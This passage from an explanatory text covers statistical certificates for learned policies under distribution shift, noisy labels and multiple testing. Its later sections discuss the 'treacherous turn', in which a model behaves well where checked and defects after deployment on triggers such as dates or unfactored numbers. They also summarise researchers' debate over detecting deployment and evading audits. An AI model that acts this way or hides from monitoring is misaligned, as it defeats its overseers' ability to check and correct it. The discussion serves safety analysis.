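If no context is more than B times as likely in deployment as in the distribution the training contexts were sampled from, then each context contributes at most B times as much to the average loss. The error rate therefore grows at most B-fold. With B = 10, a certified bound of 5% on the error rate becomes a bound of 50%.

Knowing more about the change can give a tighter limit. Suppose hail claims rise from 2% of all claims to 20%, but hail claims and other claims each look the same as before. B is again 10. At worst, the policy gets every hail claim wrong, which accounts for two of the original five percentage points of error. The other three points come from the remaining 98% of claims, so the error rate on those claims is about 3.1%. The new overall error is at most 20% + 0.8 × 3.1%, or about 22%.

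If deployment brings contexts that the original distribution never produces, B is infinite and the policy may get all of those contexts wrong. For example, an insurer that starts to cover electric scooters has no guarantee for scooter claims. But if it knows that scooters will account for at most 1% of claims and that the rest will follow the old mix, it can still conclude that the overall error will rise by at most one percentage point.

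Majumdar and colleagues derived a version of their robot bound that still holds if the distribution of environments changes by a limited amount. The designer chooses a maximum KL divergence between the deployment and training distributions, and the certificate covers every deployment distribution within that limit. If a policy fails with probability c in training environments and c′ in deployment, then kl(c′‖c) can't exceed the divergence between the two distributions, because recording only success or failure discards information that could distinguish the two distributions. The designer therefore bounds c with the usual PAC-Bayes bound, then finds the largest c′ that the chosen limit allows.

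This was tested on a simulated ground vehicle. All the obstacles in an environment had the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. The training distribution favoured small obstacles, while in the test every radius was equally likely. This change raised the average radius by 0.11 metres, or 41% of the robot's radius, and gave a KL divergence of 0.0819 nats. The B-fold rule would be useless here because the largest obstacles were almost absent from training and B is infinite.

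| Training environments | Certified success, same distribution | Certified success, any change up to 0.0819 nats | Measured success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 89.3% | 72.4% | 91.9% |
| 1,000 | 91.1% | 76.2% | 92.0% |
| 5,000 | 93.0% | 80.3% | 91.8% |
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 81.5% | 92.0% |

Allowing for the change in distribution lowers the certificate by 12 to 17 points, and more data can't remove this gap entirely. A policy that fails in 5.5% of training environments can't get a robust certificate above about 83%, because some permitted change in distribution would make it fail about 17% of the time. The method also requires a limit on the divergence between the training and deployment distributions. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate it because they had designed both distributions, but a company seldom knows how its future contexts will differ from its sample.

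Labelled data from the new distribution are more useful than a robust bound. When Majumdar and colleagues trained on 5,000 environments with the new mix of obstacles, the ordinary bound certified 89.0%, compared with 80.3% for the robust bound.

Zhu and colleagues give a bound for a language model that is already finished when the new data arrive. It is a held-out test on the new distribution, so it has no complexity term. With m′ labelled prompts from the new distribution and n′ answers to each, the accuracy there is at least the measured accuracy minus

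(1 + 1/√n′) · √( ln(2/δ) / (2m′) ).

For 4,096 prompts, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.4 percentage points.

They applied it to their four students, testing each on the other three domains. All twelve certificates were non-vacuous, and nine exceeded the base model's accuracy. The mathematics student transferred best, with a certificate on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. The text-to-SQL student's certificate on mathematics was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy. No student from another domain had a certificate above 13% on text-to-SQL. The margin would have to grow from 2.4 to 3.1 points for all twelve certificates to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

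This method needs a reliable way to label the new contexts, and its certificate holds only while the mix of those contexts stays the same. Deployment can change the mix. Once claimants learn which descriptions lead to a quick payment, more of them will write that way. People who want to get unsafe text past a safety judge will look for the prompts it misjudges, even if such prompts were extremely rare in the sample.

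### When the label is wrong

Suppose a full investigation would overturn 10% of the assessor's decisions. The policy of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ disagrees with her on at most 5.6% of claims. Whenever the policy is wrong, either she is wrong too or the policy disagrees with her, so its true error rate could be as high as 15.6%. A larger sample can reduce the 5.6% bound, but not the assessor's 10% error rate.

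Automatic checkers have the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues' text-to-SQL checker accepts a query if it returns the same result as a reference query. A query that omits the restriction to customers in France would still pass if every customer in the database were in France.

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) derives PAC-Bayes bounds that separate errors that shrink with more data from errors that don't, and identifies two sources of the second kind.

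Missing information is one thing the guarantee does not cover. For example, a patient's pain might take any value from 0 to 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. A model that receives only the report can't distinguish severities within the same tenth of the range. Its best estimate is the midpoint of that tenth, and no amount of data will improve it.

The other is a mismatch between what the user needs and what the system is allowed to output. Mguni and colleagues consider a medical model whose safety rule caps the probability it can give that a patient needs urgent care. If the correct probability is 90% and the cap is 50%, training cannot reduce the KL divergence between the model's answer and the correct one below 0.37 nats.

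Missing information usually raises the error bound in a certificate. If the insurer's assessor looks at photographs that the policy never sees, she will sometimes decide two identically worded claims differently. The policy can't match her on both, so its error on the sample goes up. Testing against the wrong standard may not raise the bound at all. If the hospital tested its medical model against the capped probabilities, the model could get a perfect score.

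The remedy is to test the policy against the standard that matters. The insurer could fix a policy, then pay for full investigations of 500 random claims and compare the results with the policy's decisions. Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Such tests are expensive, though, and for some tasks nobody can reliably determine the right answer.

### Policies that behave alike on the sample

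The single-policy bounds depend on a policy only through its losses on the sample and its prior weight. Suppose the insurer draws its sample in 2026, and a second policy makes the same decisions as the first through that year but pays every claim from 1 January 2027. The two policies have identical losses on the sample, so they get the same certificate if their prior weights are equal. Even if the extra rule takes 20 bits to describe, the second policy's certificate is 94.1% instead of 94.4%.

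The theorem still holds, because claims dated 2027 never occur under the distribution that produced the sample. This change in the mix of contexts is particularly dangerous because a policy that pursues some other goal might behave well only where people are likely to check it, whereas an ordinary policy may happen to do well in new conditions. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) uses the term "treacherous turn" for a model that seems to perform well in training but competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone.

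Michael Cohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, proposed a learner that guards against such models by asking for help. The learner imitates a human demonstrator and has no separate training phase. It keeps many models of the demonstrator, weights them by Bayes' rule, and uses the most plausible ones to give each action a cautiously low probability. The probability left over is the probability that it asks the demonstrator for help.

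For example, suppose one plausible model of the assessor gives "pay" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. If the learner uses the lower probability for each action, it pays with probability 0.6, investigates with probability 0.1 and asks her with the remaining probability of 0.3. The learner therefore never takes an action to which an accurate model gives zero probability, even if a treacherous model favours it, as long as the accurate model is among the models it consults.

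Cohen proved a limit on how likely the learner is to cause an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. He also proved that the learner's requests for help soon become rare. Unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, this guarantee requires the prior to give some weight to the true model of the demonstrator.

In the comments on Cohen's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned how many requests the learner would need. He imagined N models, of which one is correct, and N decisions. On one decision, all the bad models output the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, the output of a single bad model differs from the correct action. The learner can't tell these situations apart, so it must make a request on all N decisions. The number of requests can therefore grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the prior weight of the correct model, rather than log(1/p).

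Cohen accepted that this could happen but thought it unrealistic. He expected most wrong models to fail early, on ordinary predictions. He also expected treacherous models to tend to act at the same important moments, so one request could expose many of them. He guessed that the honest model would be simpler, because a treacherous one has to compute the honest answer and then determine when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

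Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm for a demonstrator who never acts at random. Apart from a logarithmic term, the number of requests is at most roughly the total prior weight of the malign models divided by the prior weight of the true model. Christiano agreed that this settled the question in that case, but he thought the ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, a treacherous version could easily be 100 bits shorter, and the learner might then need about 10³⁰ requests.

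Evan Hubinger at first objected that Cohen had assumed away the inner alignment problem by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah pointed out that Bayes' rule here represents the training process, which might still select a dangerous model. Hubinger accepted this but still thought most of the danger came from the ways real training differs from Bayes' rule. Gradient descent usually produces one network, so there is no honest model to overrule it. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they might all fail together. Cohen told another commenter that he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

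Kosoy and Hubinger also disagreed about whether a model could detect that it had been deployed. Kosoy proposed training a predictor entirely in synthetic environments. If the predictor runs safely in n of them, each for as long as the planned deployment, its chance of failing in deployment should be around 1/n. The reasoning is the same as in the bound for perfect agreement, with each environment as one context.

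Hubinger agreed that this could work for random failures but not for failures with a trigger. His example was a model that fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The trainers could not test for this failure because they would need the factors to trigger it. He also expected any competitive model to have access to internet text, from which it could infer the date and how closely people were monitoring it.

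Kosoy answered that she was assuming training and deployment environments came from the same distribution, in which case no trigger could distinguish them. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty lay in this assumption but said he would "seriously question the practical applicability" of it.

Kosoy's argument is valid, but Hubinger's doubt matters more for certificates. The analyst always draws the sample before deployment, so a model that reads dates, news or records of its own past use can later receive inputs that could not have been in the sample. A certificate can't rule out a policy that responds to such inputs.

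The insurer can check for such changes by having the assessor review a random 1% of live claims, provided the policy has no way to detect which ones she will see. If the policy starts paying every claim on 1 January, it will decide about 100 claims, on average, before she reviews one. This delay may be acceptable for small claims, but not where a single decision could do irreparable harm. Cohen's learner avoids the delay by sending a request before it acts, but it may need to send far too many.

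### What the confidence level means

The 99% confidence in Majumdar and colleagues' drone certificate refers to the draw of the training environments. It does not mean the resulting policy has a 99% chance of being good.

These probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose 1,000 vendors each offer the insurer one model. Ten of the models are 95% accurate, and the other 990 guess by coin toss. The insurer tests each model on its own sample of 100 claims and computes a 95% certificate from Hoeffding's inequality. A model needs at least 63 matches for its certificate to exceed 50%. All ten good models will almost certainly reach 63, but so will about six of the guessing models. More than a third of the models that seem better than guessing are then no better, although each certificate had at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

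An insurer choosing among the vendors should divide δ by 1,000. A model then needs at least 73 matches, and the chance that any coin-tosser will reach that is only about 0.2%. To state the probability that a particular model is good, the insurer would also need to know how common good models are, which a PAC-Bayes prior need not reflect.

The same issue arises if the insurer issues a new certificate every year. With a fresh sample and δ = 0.05 each time, the chance of at least one false certificate in 20 years could reach 64%. Dividing δ by 20 keeps the overall chance below 5%. For a fixed policy and 10,000 claims a year, this raises Hoeffding's margin from 1.2 to 1.7 points.

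Dividing δ does not, however, allow the insurer to adjust the prior to fit a sample and then reuse that sample. Suppose its 97% model has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and a certificate of 78.3%. If the insurer raises that weight to 1/2 and repeats the calculation on the same claims, the formula gives 95.6%. The bound does not guarantee this figure, because the prior now depends on the sample.
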